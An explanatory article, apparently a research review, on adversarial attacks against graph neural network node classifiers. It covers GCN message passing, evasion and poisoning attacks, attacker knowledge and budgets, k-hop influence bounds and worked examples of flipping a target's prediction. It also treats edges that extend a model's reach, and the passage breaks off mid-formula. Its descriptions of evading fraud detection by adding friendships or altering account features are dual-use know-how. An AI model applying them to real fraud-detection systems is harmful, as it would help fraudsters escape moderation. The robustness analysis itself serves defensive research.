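# Which inputs an attacker can corrupt to change a graph neural network's prediction for one node, and why the k-hop neighbourhood is the usual choice

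## How a graph neural network classifies a node, and how it can be attacked

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that works on networks, such as accounts linked by friendships or papers linked by citations. It is often used to sort the members of a network into classes. Its prediction for each member depends on that member's own description and those of the members around it. This is usually more accurate than using the member's description alone, but it also gives an attacker more ways to change the prediction. To make the model misclassify one account, an attacker might alter that account, alter other accounts, add or cut links, tamper with the model's stored numbers, or corrupt the data from which the model learned. These routes differ in how strongly they change the prediction and in who can use them.

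### Nodes, edges and features

A social network's operator who wants to find fake accounts can represent the network as a graph, in which each account is a node and each friendship is an edge between two nodes. Nodes that share an edge are neighbours, and a node's degree is the number of neighbours it has. The operator also has a list of numbers describing each account, in a fixed order, called the node's features. The list contains the account's age in days, its posts per week and, for each of a thousand common words, a 1 if the account has ever used the word and a 0 if it has not.

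If there are N accounts with D features each, the features form an N × D matrix X. The friendships form an N × N adjacency matrix A, with a 1 where the row's account and the column's account are friends and a 0 elsewhere. The model receives no other information about the network.

Suppose moderators have checked a few hundred accounts by hand and labelled them genuine or fake. Predicting the labels of the rest is a node classification task. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on graph neural networks, lists other examples, such as finding the role of a protein in a biological network or the topic of a paper in a citation network.

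Edges help because neighbours often belong to the same class, a pattern called homophily. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) gives an exception, in which fraudulent accounts connect to legitimate ones for cover. Averaging over neighbours then erases the signal needed to detect the fraud.

### Message passing and the GCN layer

Nearly all GNNs use a procedure called message passing. The name comes from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017), which described several existing models within one framework. Each node's initial representation is its features. A layer then computes a new representation for each node in two steps. It first combines the current representations of the node's neighbours, using a sum, an average or another operation that ignores their order, and then merges the result with the node's own representation.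 The same trained weights apply to every node, so one model can run on a graph of any size.

The standard example is the graph convolutional network, or GCN, which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer of it is

$$H' = \sigma(\hat{A} H W)$$

where

- H holds the current representations, one row per node. Before the first layer, H is simply X.
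- Â holds the coefficients with which the layer adds nodes' representations together. To build it, Kipf and Welling first give every node a self-loop, an edge to itself, so that its own representation enters the sum: Ã = A + I, where I is the identity matrix. They then scale by degree: Â = D̃^(−1/2) Ã D̃^(−1/2), where D̃ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of Ã.
- W holds the trained weights, which turn each row of ÂH into a new row of numbers.
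- σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The usual choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Written out for two accounts v and u with degrees d_v and d_u, the coefficient is

$$\hat{A}_{vu} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}$$

if they are friends or are the same account, and zero otherwise. Suppose account v has three friends: a newcomer with no other friends, an ordinary user with 8 friends and a celebrity with 99. The newcomer's representation enters v's sum with coefficient 1/√(4·2) ≈ 0.35, the ordinary user's with 1/√(4·9) ≈ 0.17 and the celebrity's with 1/√(4·100) = 0.05. The coefficient on v's own representation is 1/4. So the newcomer counts seven times as much as the celebrity, and more than v itself, which is worth remembering when an attacker can create accounts.

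Kipf and Welling's classifier stacks two such layers:

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\big)$$

The softmax turns each node's final scores into positive numbers that add up to one, which the operator can read as class probabilities. For a dataset with 1,433 features and 7 classes, a model with the 16 hidden units that Kipf and Welling used has only 1,433 × 16 + 16 × 7 = 23,040 numbers in its two weight matrices.

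Graph neural networks still usually have two layers, so a node's prediction depends only on nodes at most two edges away. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.71 with one layer and 0.80 with two. Adding more layers mostly doesn't help. Kipf and Welling tried up to ten and got their best results with two or three. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, still describe two-layer GCNs as the most commonly used variant. They attribute this to over-smoothing, in which many rounds of averaging make the nodes' representations too alike to tell apart.

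### Training, inference and the test nodes

Training adjusts the weights W⁽⁰⁾ and W⁽¹⁾ step by step to reduce a loss computed from the model's output and the known labels. The loss is large when the model gives the correct classes low probability. Inference evaluates the formula with the trained weights, which stay fixed.

Kipf and Welling used only 20 labels per class, but they ran the model on the whole graph throughout training, so the features and edges of the unlabelled nodes also influenced the weights. In this setting, called transductive learning, the test nodes are in the training graph and only their labels are missing, whereas ordinary machine learning doesn't use test examples until inference. A social network that gains accounts every hour needs inductive learning, in which the test nodes are new. *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs* (Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec,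 2017) introduced GraphSAGE for that case, a method that trains a function to compute representations for nodes absent during training.

This distinction determines how to interpret an attack experiment. Zügner and colleagues argued that under transductive learning, an attack on a test node is also an attack on the training data, because the model uses both during training. They therefore considered it unrealistic to keep the weights fixed, and retrained the model on the manipulated graph.

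Many later experiments hold the weights fixed on the same transductive datasets. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that this is, strictly speaking, an inductive setting in which the attacker's changes are the only new part of the test graph. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) explains that a defender who had the clean graph during training can reach perfect robustness just by remembering it. Claims of robustness from transductive experiments therefore deserve some suspicion, at least where the defence could have stored the clean graph in some form. A more realistic test gives the defender a clean part of the graph and lets the attacker perturb the rest as it arrives. The 2025 paper nonetheless uses the transductive set-up in its own experiments, following earlier work.

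### Describing an attack

An attacker may want the model to misclassify one node or to become less accurate across the whole graph. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) calls the first a local attack and the second a global attack. A global attacker has to spread a limited number of changes over many nodes and does best to choose those whose predictions are easiest to change, while a local attacker can use every change on a single prediction. In a local attack, the target node is the one whose prediction the attacker wants to change. The attacker nodes are those whose features or edges the attacker can change, and the target need not be among them. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them so that the model misclassifies another account that the fraudster does not control.

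Timing matters as well. In an evasion attack the model has already trained on the clean graph (A, X), and the attacker hands it a changed graph (A′, X′) at inference. In a poisoning attack the changes come before or during training, so the model learns from (A′, X′) and its weights differ too. With θ for all the weights and L for the training loss,

$$\text{evasion: } \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A, X) \qquad \text{poisoning: } \theta^* = \arg\min_\theta L(\theta; A', X')$$

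and in both cases the prediction under attack is the model's output on (A′, X′) with weights θ*. Poisoning is harder to plan, because judging a candidate change means working out what the model would learn from it. Someone who edits the stored weights after training is doing neither of these things.

*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) sorts attackers into three grades by what they know. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and the labels, and a black-box attacker has neither. A grey-box attacker has the training data and labels but not the model, and can train a stand-in, called a surrogate, attack that, and hope the changes also work on the real model. Ngo and colleagues consider full knowledge a strong and often unrealistic assumption, but Geisler and colleagues assume it because a defender wants to know the worst case. What an attacker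 knows is separate from what it can change. For example, the default attacker of Zügner and colleagues knows the entire dataset but can change only part of it.

The budget, written Δ, caps the number or size of the changes. For 0-or-1 features and undirected edges, Zügner and colleagues write it as

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta$$

so that each flipped feature costs one unit and each added or removed edge costs one unit. With Δ = 5, an attacker could change three words and two friendships. Nothing about real networks guarantees that prices are equal in this way. Posting a new word is free, whereas getting a stranger to accept a friend request may not be. Where features are continuous quantities, the budget limits the total size of the changes instead of their count.

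Zügner and colleagues thought limiting only the number of changes was too permissive, so they added two tests of whether a change would stand out. The altered graph's degree distribution must stay statistically close to the original, and the attacker may add a word to a node only if that word appears often enough elsewhere alongside words the node already has.

Last comes the measure of success. The margin of node v, whose correct class is y, is the score g of that class minus the highest score among the others:

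$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

If the model gives a fake account 0.8 for "fake" and 0.2 for "genuine", the margin is 0.6. If an attack shifts the scores to 0.45 and 0.55, the margin is −0.1 and the model classifies the account as genuine. A negative margin means the node is misclassified. Some work computes the margin from the raw scores before the softmax, which changes its size but not its sign. A wide margin gives some protection, but how much depends on how far each permitted change can move it.

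### The citation datasets

Most experiments in this field use the small citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. The nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, the features record which words a paper contains, and the classes are topics. Cora's seven classes are subfields of AI. *A Practical Tutorial on Graph Neural Networks* (2020) repeats Cora's nickname, "the MNIST of graph-based learning", which refers to a collection of handwritten digits long used to develop image classifiers. The figures below for these three networks come from Kipf and Welling, and those for OGB-arXiv, a larger citation network, come from Ngo and colleagues. The average degree is twice the number of edges divided by the number of nodes.

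| Dataset | Nodes | Edges | Features | Classes | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 1,433 | 7 | 4.0 |
| CiteSeer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 3,703 | 6 | 2.8 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 500 | 3 | 4.5 |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 128 | 40 | 13.8 |

Two papers that both mention CiteSeer may have used different versions of the graph. Zügner and colleagues kept only its largest connected component, which has 2,110 nodes, and used a related dataset called Cora-ML instead of the standard Cora.

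These graphs are tiny compared with the systems that attackers would care about. Geisler and colleagues complained in 2021 that researchers often counted PubMed as large, and they studied local attacks on a graph of 111 million nodes. Ngo and colleagues say that even OGB-arXiv is small by industry standards. In *Position*, Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025) complain that small datasets give noisy results in graph learning generally, so a narrow gap between two attacks or two defences on Cora may mean little.

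Low degree is probably the more serious limitation. In a GCN layer, one newly created friend supplies about a quarter of the total coefficient in the target's next representation if everyone in the graph has four friends, but only about 3% if everyone has 400. Ngo and colleagues therefore doubt that attacks developed on sparse graphs will work on real networks, whose average degrees are much higher.

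How much the edges contribute also varies, even among these three. Kipf and Welling compared their GCN with a plain neural network that used each paper's own words and ignored citations. On Cora, the GCN reached 81.5% accuracy and the plain network 55.1%. The gap was smaller on PubMed, where they reached 79.0% and 71.4%. The edges' contribution could differ again in a fraud network, where edges may be camouflage.

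Because the layer formula is the same on any graph, experiments on Cora can show how a GCN responds to a given change, but not whether anyone could make that change. An edge in Cora is a citation in a published paper, which no outsider can delete, so the attacker's ability to delete it is an assumption of the experiment. Data from working social networks would be a better guide, but Bechler-Speicher and colleagues note that such data is often sensitive, which limits who can study it.

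## What the prediction for one node depends on

Each GCN layer mixes the representations of an account's friends. By the second layer, those representations already include some of the features of the friends' own friends, so the account receives information from two steps away. Counting steps gives a strict limit on which accounts can affect a prediction, and a little more algebra gives the strength of each account's effect.

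### Why k layers reach k hops

The distance between two nodes is the number of edges, or hops, on the shortest path between them. The k-hop neighbourhood of a target node v contains every other node at most k hops away. In a message-passing network with k layers, the output for v depends only on

- the weights of the k layers
- v's own features
- the features of the nodes in v's k-hop neighbourhood
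- the edges among these nodes that have at least one end within k − 1 hops of v.

The proof is by induction on the number of layers. With no layers, v's representation is its features, so the claim holds for k = 0. Suppose it holds for k layers at every node. The next layer computes v's representation only from the k-layer representations of v and its neighbours, the edges that touch v, and the layer's weights. By assumption, the representation of a neighbour u depends only on features at most k hops from u, which are at most k + 1 hops from v because u is one hop from v. The edges that u's representation depends on are likewise at most one hop further from v than from u. The claim therefore holds for k + 1 layers.

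The argument holds when the coefficients in each layer's sum are fixed. In a GCN, they depend on node degrees, and the degree of an outermost node includes edges that lead out of the neighbourhood. Those edges can therefore affect the prediction, which is one of several exceptions to strict locality.

Bianchi (2026), in *Reachability is not enough*, proves the same limit for a broader class of networks. Only an operation that combines nodes across an edge adds a hop, so nonlinear functions, extra computation at a single node and connections that skip layers add none. In one experiment, a network had to copy one of five labels from a marked node to another node further along a path. A model with a reach of 20 hops was right 95% of the time at distance 20 but only 20% of the time at distance 21, the same as guessing among the five labels. In another, Bianchi removed everything more than three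 hops from an atom in a molecule, and the predictions of a three-layer network stayed the same to within about one part in ten million.

Some nodes within k hops may have no effect either. Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* that if each layer sums over a node's neighbours but not the node itself, the output depends only on nodes reachable by a walk of exactly k steps. In a two-layer network of this kind, a direct friend of the target would have no effect unless the two had a friend in common. The self-loops in a GCN prevent this, because a walk can stay at the same node for a step.

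A graph neural network's prediction for one node depends on the weights, the node's own features, the features of its k-hop neighbourhood and the graph's edges. Descriptions often leave the edges implicit in the word "neighbourhood", but they determine which nodes' features are summed and with what coefficients. In a social network, an attacker who adds one friendship can change both without altering any account's features or any weight.

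### The linearised score

The locality result separates nodes that can matter from nodes that can't, but it gives no strengths. For those, Zügner and colleagues simplified the two-layer GCN by removing the ReLU. The scores before the softmax then become Â(ÂXW⁽⁰⁾)W⁽¹⁾ = Â²XW, where W = W⁽⁰⁾W⁽¹⁾ is a single matrix with one row per feature and one column per class. Mafi and colleagues write the same model for any number of layers as Â^k X W. The scores of the target v are row v of this product:

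$$\text{score}(v) = \sum_{u} [\hat{A}^k]_{vu}\, x_u W$$

where x_u is the row of features of node u. Each determinant has its own place in the formula:

- The edges appear only in Â^k. Its entry [Â^k]_vu is the influence coefficient of u on v.
- The target's own features are x_v, in the term where u = v.
- The neighbours' features are the x_u in the other terms.
- The weights are W, which multiplies every node's features alike.

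The product x_u W has one number per class, which is the evidence that u's features supply for that class. Comparing the correct class y with a rival class c turns this evidence into a single number per node, its signal s_u = x_u(w_y − w_c), where w_y and w_c are the columns of W for the two classes. With only two classes, the margin before the softmax is then

$$M_v = \sum_u [\hat{A}^k]_{vu}\, s_u$$

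If account u starts using word i, the margin of v changes by [Â^k]_vu (W_iy − W_ic). The first factor depends only on the graph and the second only on the weights, so the best word to add is the same at every node where the attacker can add it. Several attacks plan their changes on the linearised model because the effect of each change is this simple to calculate.

The coefficients also have a concrete meaning. Multiplying out Â^k gives a sum over all walks of k steps from v to u, where staying put counts as a step. Each walk contributes

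$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}} \prod_{w} \frac{1}{d_w+1}$$

where w runs over the k − 1 intermediate stops. If u is more than k hops away there is no such walk, and the coefficient is zero. A well-connected account in the middle of a walk weakens it more than an equally well-connected account at the end, because the end's degree enters only through its square root.

These coefficients are an approximation because a real GCN includes a ReLU. When a hidden unit's input is negative, a small change in that input has no effect. If all of a friend's first-layer hidden units have negative inputs, small changes to accounts that reach the target only through that friend do not affect the prediction, whatever their coefficients. A larger change can make a unit's input positive, and changing a word from 0 to 1 may be large enough to do this.

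### A worked example

In a small example, four accounts are linked by friendship in a path, c–a–v–b, and a two-layer linearised GCN makes a prediction for the target, v. Counting one self-loop per node, the degrees are 2 for c and b, and 3 for a and v.

The only two-step walk from v to c goes through a, so c's coefficient is 1/√(3·2) × 1/3 ≈ 0.136. Two walks lead to a, one that stays at v before moving to a and one that moves to a and stays there. Each contributes 1/√(3·3) × 1/3, for a total of about 0.222. The other two coefficients are calculated the same way. Let the features of v, a and b give a signal of +1 for the correct class and those of c a signal of −1.

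| Node | Hops from v | Influence coefficient | Signal | Contribution to the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0.389 | +1 | +0.389 |
| a | 1 | 0.222 | +1 | +0.222 |
| b | 1 | 0.340 | +1 | +0.340 |
| c | 2 | 0.136 | −1 | −0.136 |

The margin is 0.815, so the model classifies v correctly. Suppose an attacker can reverse some accounts' signals from +1 to −1.

| Change | Margin of v |
|---|---|
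| None | 0.815 |
| Reverse a | 0.371 |
| Reverse b | 0.135 |
| Reverse v | 0.037 |
| Reverse a and b | −0.310 |
| Reverse the sign of every weight | −0.815 |

The target has the largest single coefficient, 0.389, but completely reversing its features leaves the prediction barely correct. The two friends' coefficients add up to 0.562, so reversing both friends' features changes the prediction even if the target's features stay the same.

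Reversing one signal lowers the margin by twice the node's coefficient. The prediction therefore flips when the coefficients of the reversed nodes add up to more than 0.408, half the margin. The target's coefficient alone is just below this, but the coefficients of any two of v, a and b add up to more. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (Ma, Deng and Mei, 2021) derives a general rule of this form for an attacker who adds the same change to the features of several nodes. The model misclassifies a node once the summed influence of the attacker nodes on it, which depends only on the graph, passes a threshold that differs from node to node. This threshold is the node's margin divided by the effect of the change on the class scores.

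When v's signal reverses, the prediction stays the same only because we assume that no signal can go below −1. If the attacker could push v's signal to −1.1, the margin would be negative and control of v alone would be enough to change the prediction. A coefficient measures the effect of one unit of signal, but how many units an attacker can change at a given node depends on the features and the attacker's access.

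The weights work differently, because they multiply everyone's features. Reversing all their signs turns every margin into its negative, so with two classes the prediction flips for every node in the graph whose margin is not zero. In the full GCN with its ReLU, reversing the last layer's weights W⁽¹⁾ is enough, since no nonlinear function comes between them and the scores. In Kipf and Welling's model for Cora, that layer has only 112 of the 23,040 weights. (With Cora's seven classes, a reversal makes every correct prediction wrong but doesn't make every wrong one right.)

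### Influence as a random walk

The coefficients in the example are nearly probabilities. In *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2018) measured how strongly u affects v in a network that keeps its ReLU. They took the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every number in v's final representation with respect to every feature of u, and added up the absolute values of its entries. Dividing each node's sum by the total over all nodes gives v's influence distribution, whose shares add up to one.

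They then compared the influence distribution of v with a random walk that starts at v and at each step either stays put or moves to a neighbour, with every option equally likely. They proved that in a k-layer GCN the influence distribution equals, in expectation, the distribution of the walk's position after k steps. The proof uses the chain rule to expand the Jacobian into a sum over walks. Each walk contributes the product of the averaging coefficients along it, the product of the layers' weights, and a factor for each route through the hidden units, which is 1 if every ReLU on the route is active and 0 otherwise. On average the last two factors are the same for every walk, so they cancel in the division that defines the influence distribution.

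The theorem assumes that each layer takes a plain average over the node and its neighbours, instead of using Kipf and Welling's symmetric scaling, and that every path through the ReLUs is active with the same probability. The second assumption is clearly false of a trained network, where the features and weights determine which units are active. The result therefore describes averages and can be wrong for a particular target. Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of trained GCNs with random-walk distributions and found them similar, which is encouraging, but they judged this by eye on a few nodes.

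Going back to symmetric scaling is simple in the linearised model. If P_vu is the probability that the walk from v is at u after k steps, then

$$[\hat{A}^k]_{vu} = \sqrt{\frac{d_v+1}{d_u+1}}\; P_{vu}$$

On the four-account path, the probabilities are 0.389 for v, 0.222 for a, 0.278 for b and 0.111 for c. The coefficients of b and c are higher than their probabilities because those accounts have fewer friends than v. Xu and colleagues call the difference between coefficients and probabilities small, especially when the two accounts' degrees are close. Bianchi shows that this difference doesn't change how range generally grows with depth, as long as the ratio of the highest degree to the lowest stays bounded.

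In a social network that ratio can be very large. Suppose v has 99 friends, of whom 98 have 99 friends each and one is a newcomer with no other friend. In a two-layer linearised GCN the newcomer's coefficient is 0.036, which is 180 times that of an ordinary friend who shares no friends with v and more than twice v's own coefficient of 0.015. The newcomer's coefficient is therefore larger than v's with two layers, as it is with one.

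The random-walk picture also explains how influence spreads with depth. A walk keeps retracing its steps, so after k steps on a path or a grid it typically ends only about √k hops from its start. Bianchi concludes that doubling the range of a graph neural network on such a graph takes about four times as many layers. Social networks, according to Xu and colleagues, tend to have a densely connected core with sparse, tree-like parts around it. A walk that starts in the core can spread over almost the whole graph within a few steps, whereas a walk from the sparse part stays among a few accounts until it reaches the core. The same model's predictions for two targets in the same network can therefore depend on very different numbers of accounts.

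Training narrows the range further. *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) measures a trained network's range as the average distance of its influence distribution. For v in the four-account example, this is about 0.77 hops. Bianchi uses the radius that contains 90% of the influence. On a task where distant nodes mattered, this radius was about 10 hops for one 20-layer network and under 4 hops for another that could also use 20 layers but had learned to rely mostly on three to seven. The k-hop neighbourhood is an outer limit, and most of the sensitivity may lie well inside it.

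### Bounds on the influence of distant nodes

Results that don't rely on random ReLUs come from research on over-squashing, the loss of information when messages from a rapidly growing number of nodes have to fit into vectors of fixed size. In that research, weak sensitivity to distant nodes is considered a defect, but it also protects a prediction against attackers who corrupt those nodes.

Topping and colleagues consider a general message-passing network in which one function computes the messages and another updates each node. They assume that both are differentiable, with derivatives never larger than β for the messages and α for the updates. For a node u exactly k hops from v, a k-layer network then satisfies

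$$\left|\frac{\partial h_v^{(k)}}{\partial x_u}\right| \le (\alpha\beta)^k\, [\hat{A}^k]_{vu}$$

The influence coefficient is also an upper bound on the sensitivity of a nonlinear network. The result is for one number per node, which simplifies the notation. The restriction to exactly k hops matters more, because it means that every k-step walk from v to u is a shortest path, and the entry of Â^k includes all such paths.

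Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, removed both restrictions for a narrower class of networks that includes common models such as the GCN. In their networks each layer multiplies a node's own representation and the sum over its neighbours by weight matrices, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function. For any two nodes, the sum of the absolute derivatives after k layers is at most

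$$(c\,w\,p)^k\, [S^k]_{vu}$$

where c bounds the slope of the nonlinear function (1 for ReLU), w is the largest entry in any weight matrix, p is the number of units in each layer, and S is a matrix of self-loops and edges that takes the place of Â. The first factor depends only on the model and the second only on the graph. Larger weights or wider layers raise the ceiling for every pair of nodes at once, so a model can't use them to become more sensitive to one distant node alone.

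Such bounds can be very loose. With 16 units per layer and a largest weight of 0.5, the first factor is 8² = 64 for two layers. A high bound therefore doesn't prove that u matters much to v, although a low one proves that it can't. Di Giovanni and colleagues also show that sensitivity falls exponentially with distance if few walks connect the two nodes and the smallest degree in the graph is greater than 2cwp. The second condition is hard to meet in a social network, where some accounts have only one friend, because 2cwp must then be below 1. In the example above, it is 16. Di Giovanni and colleagues describe the smallest degree as a worst case, so sensitivity may well fall faster than the condition suggests.

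### How fast the neighbourhood grows

Each distant node has less influence on the prediction, but there are more of them. If every account has d friends and no two routes lead to the same account, the number of accounts within k hops is d + d(d − 1) + d(d − 1)² + …, with k terms. For k = 2 this is d².

The table applies the formula to the average degrees of five real networks. Cora and OGB-arXiv are citation networks. DBLP links co-authors in computer science, and *Influence Ranking Improvement via Link Addition in Social Networks* (2026) gives its average degree as 6.62. Penn94 links university students who are Facebook friends, and its average degree follows from the 41,554 nodes and 1,362,229 edges that *Bridging Computational Social Science and Deep Learning* (2025) lists. In the Reddit network, from Xu and colleagues, the nodes are posts, and an edge joins two posts if the same user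 commented on both. "All" means the formula gives more nodes than the network has. The last column is the target's own coefficient in a two-layer linearised GCN, which is 1/(d + 1) when all degrees are equal.

| Network | Average degree | Within 1 hop | Within 2 hops | Within 3 hops | Target's own coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 4.0 | 4 | 16 | 52 | 0.20 |
| DBLP | 6.6 | 7 | 44 | 250 | 0.13 |
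| OGB-arXiv | 13.8 | 14 | 190 | 2,450 | 0.07 |
| Penn94 | 65.6 | 66 | 4,300 | all | 0.015 |
| Reddit | 492 | 492 | all | all | 0.002 |

These are rough estimates. Real networks contain many triangles, in which two friends of an account are also friends with each other. Triangles lower the count because several routes lead to the same account. Hubs, which are accounts with many friends, raise it because they appear in many neighbourhoods.

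If all nodes have the same degree, we can also calculate how the total influence is divided among them. At Cora's average degree and with two layers, the target has a coefficient of 0.20, its four neighbours have 0.08 each (0.32 together), and the twelve nodes two hops away have 0.04 each (0.48 together). At Penn94's average degree, the neighbours have about 0.00045 each (0.03 together), while the accounts two hops away share about 0.96. An attacker with one randomly placed account in a network like Penn94 therefore has almost no effect on the target, even though the neighbourhood as a whole almost entirely determines the prediction.

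Triangles also change this division. A friend who has t friends in common with the target has a coefficient of (2 + t)/(d + 1)², because each shared friend adds another two-step walk. In a network where everyone has 66 friends, a friend with 20 friends in common with the target counts eleven times as much as a friend with none, but that coefficient is still only 0.005, a third of the target's own.

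## When nodes more than k hops away still matter

Because a GCN's coefficients depend on degrees, an edge just outside the neighbourhood can change a prediction even when the features at its far end cannot. An attacker who adds edges also changes which nodes are in the neighbourhood, and some newer models pass information between nodes that share no edge at all. The weights stay fixed throughout what follows. (Retraining is a separate matter, since any node in the training graph can then affect the weights.)

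### Degrees at the boundary

In the four-account path c–a–v–b, suppose a new account e befriends c. Account e is three hops from v, so in a two-layer linearised GCN its features have a coefficient of zero and cannot affect v. But the new edge gives c a second friend, which lowers c's coefficient from 0.136 to 1/√(3·3) × 1/3 ≈ 0.111. Since c's signal was −1, v's margin rises from 0.815 to 0.840.

An edge can affect the prediction for v in a k-layer GCN if a k-step walk from v crosses it, which requires one of its ends to be within k − 1 hops of v. It can also affect the prediction by changing the degree of a node on such a walk, which only requires an end within k hops. Adding or removing an edge can therefore matter if and only if at least one of its ends is within k hops of v, counting v itself as distance zero.

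This is one hop further than with fixed coefficients, because of the symmetric scaling. If each layer took a plain average instead, a coefficient would depend only on the degree of the node receiving the message. Messages received by a node k hops away can't reach the target within k layers, so that node's degree wouldn't matter.

The degree effect is limited. Giving m new friends to an account u that is exactly k hops away multiplies u's coefficient by √((d_u+1)/(d_u+m+1)), which can bring it close to zero but can't reverse its sign. Deleting edges can do more. If u has 99 friends and the attacker deletes every friendship except the one leading towards v, u's coefficient rises by a factor of √(100/2) ≈ 7. In both cases the attacker changes how much u's existing features count but does not choose those features. The access required is modest, though, because e only had to befriend a friend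 of one of v's friends.

### A new edge moves the boundary

Suppose e also gains an edge to v. The coefficient of e rises from zero to 0.168, and that of c rises from 0.111 to 0.192 because walks from v can now reach c through e as well as through a. If e's signal is −1, v's margin falls from 0.840 to 0.427, although no node's features have changed.

The k-hop boundary therefore holds only while the graph's edges stay fixed. An attacker who can add edges can bring any node within k hops of the target. In a social network, this requires the target, or an account fewer than k hops from it, to accept a friend request.

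In *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021) based an attack on this observation. Without knowledge of the model, its task or the labels, the attack adds or deletes edges at the target so that the new k-hop neighbourhood overlaps as little as possible with the old one. They measure this with the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the fraction of nodes in either neighbourhood that are in both. Finding the best set of edges is NP-hard even for k = 2, so they trained a network to choose edges one at a time, using a learned approximation of the distance. They report that the attack is up to 50% more effective than earlier black-box attacks.

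However, a large change to the neighbourhood may change the prediction very little. Suppose a target has 16 accounts within two hops, as it would at Cora's average degree, and befriends a celebrity with 99 friends. This adds 100 accounts to the neighbourhood, for a Jaccard distance of 0.86, but the celebrity's own coefficient is only about 0.007.

### Models with a longer reach

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, extended the reach of a GCN without adding layers. Their model first computes class scores H from each node's own features and then spreads the scores through the graph with a version of PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages:

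$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\alpha\,(I-(1-\alpha)\hat{A})^{-1}H\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\alpha\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^j \hat{A}^j H\Big)$$

Here α is the probability that a random walk jumps back to its starting node at each step. The sum includes walks of every length, so every account with a path to the target has a positive coefficient. With α = 0.1, walks longer than two steps carry 0.9³ ≈ 73% of the weight, though many of them end close to where they began. A larger α shifts weight towards nodes closer to the target.

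The exact version needs a full N × N matrix, which ran out of memory on PubMed. Klicpera and colleagues therefore also give an approximation that repeats the step Z ← (1−α)ÂZ + αH. After K repetitions it reaches nodes up to K hops away, so the usual k-hop limit applies with K in place of k. In their four datasets, the average shortest path between two nodes is 5 to 10 hops, so K = 10 would reach much of the graph.

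A virtual node is an extra node joined to all the others. Any two nodes are then at most two hops apart, so two layers are enough for a change anywhere in the graph to reach the target. *Understanding Virtual Nodes* (Southern, Di Giovanni and colleagues, 2024) proved that if the virtual node averages the representations it receives, all nodes more than two hops from the target in the original graph have exactly the same influence on it over two layers. In a network of a million accounts, one distant account supplies a millionth of that average. An attacker with a handful of accounts therefore gains almost nothing this way, but one with 100,000 bots supplies a tenth of the average. If the virtual node sums the representations instead, each account's contribution is not divided by the number of nodes.

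Normalisation over the whole graph also lets distant nodes affect the target. Between layers, some networks subtract each hidden unit's mean over all nodes and divide by its standard deviation. If the model computes these statistics at inference, a change to a distant account shifts them and so changes the target's representation. The shift is usually tiny, but where features have no upper limit, one account with an enormous value can inflate the standard deviation and squeeze the other accounts' values together. Standard batch normalisation avoids this because at inference it uses averages stored during training.

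Graph transformers remove the boundary most completely. In each layer, the model computes a score w_vu for the target v and every node u from their two representations. A softmax turns the scores into weights

$$\alpha_{vu} = \frac{e^{w_{vu}}}{\sum_j e^{w_{vj}}}$$

and v's new representation is the weighted sum over all nodes. This is global attention. A distant account can reach v in one layer, and its weight depends on its features, so an attacker might choose features that give it a high weight. It also enters the denominator, which lowers the weights of all the other accounts.

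Attention of this kind ignores the edges, so most graph transformers also use positional encodings, numbers that describe where nodes are in the graph. Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) studied three common types in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*. One, used in Graphormer, adds to w_vu a learned number that depends on how many hops separate v and u. A new edge between two distant accounts can shorten paths that start at v, and so change v's attention weights directly. Another, used in GRIT, is based on the probabilities that short random walks from one node end at another. A distant edge changes these only for pairs of nodes near that edge, but global attention then carries the effect to v.

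SAN and GPS use eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian matrix, L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), where D is the diagonal matrix of degrees. An eigenvector assigns one number to each node, and multiplying it by L only scales these numbers by a common factor, the eigenvalue. The model attaches the target's numbers from several eigenvectors to the target's features. Each eigenvector depends on the whole graph, so an edge anywhere can change the target's input. Even a two-layer GCN could be affected by edges more than two hops away if it took these numbers as features.

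The change can also be abrupt. To a first approximation, when L changes by δL, eigenvector u_i gains a multiple of every other eigenvector u_j, with the factor

$$\frac{u_j^{\mathsf T}\,\delta L\,u_i}{\lambda_i-\lambda_j}$$

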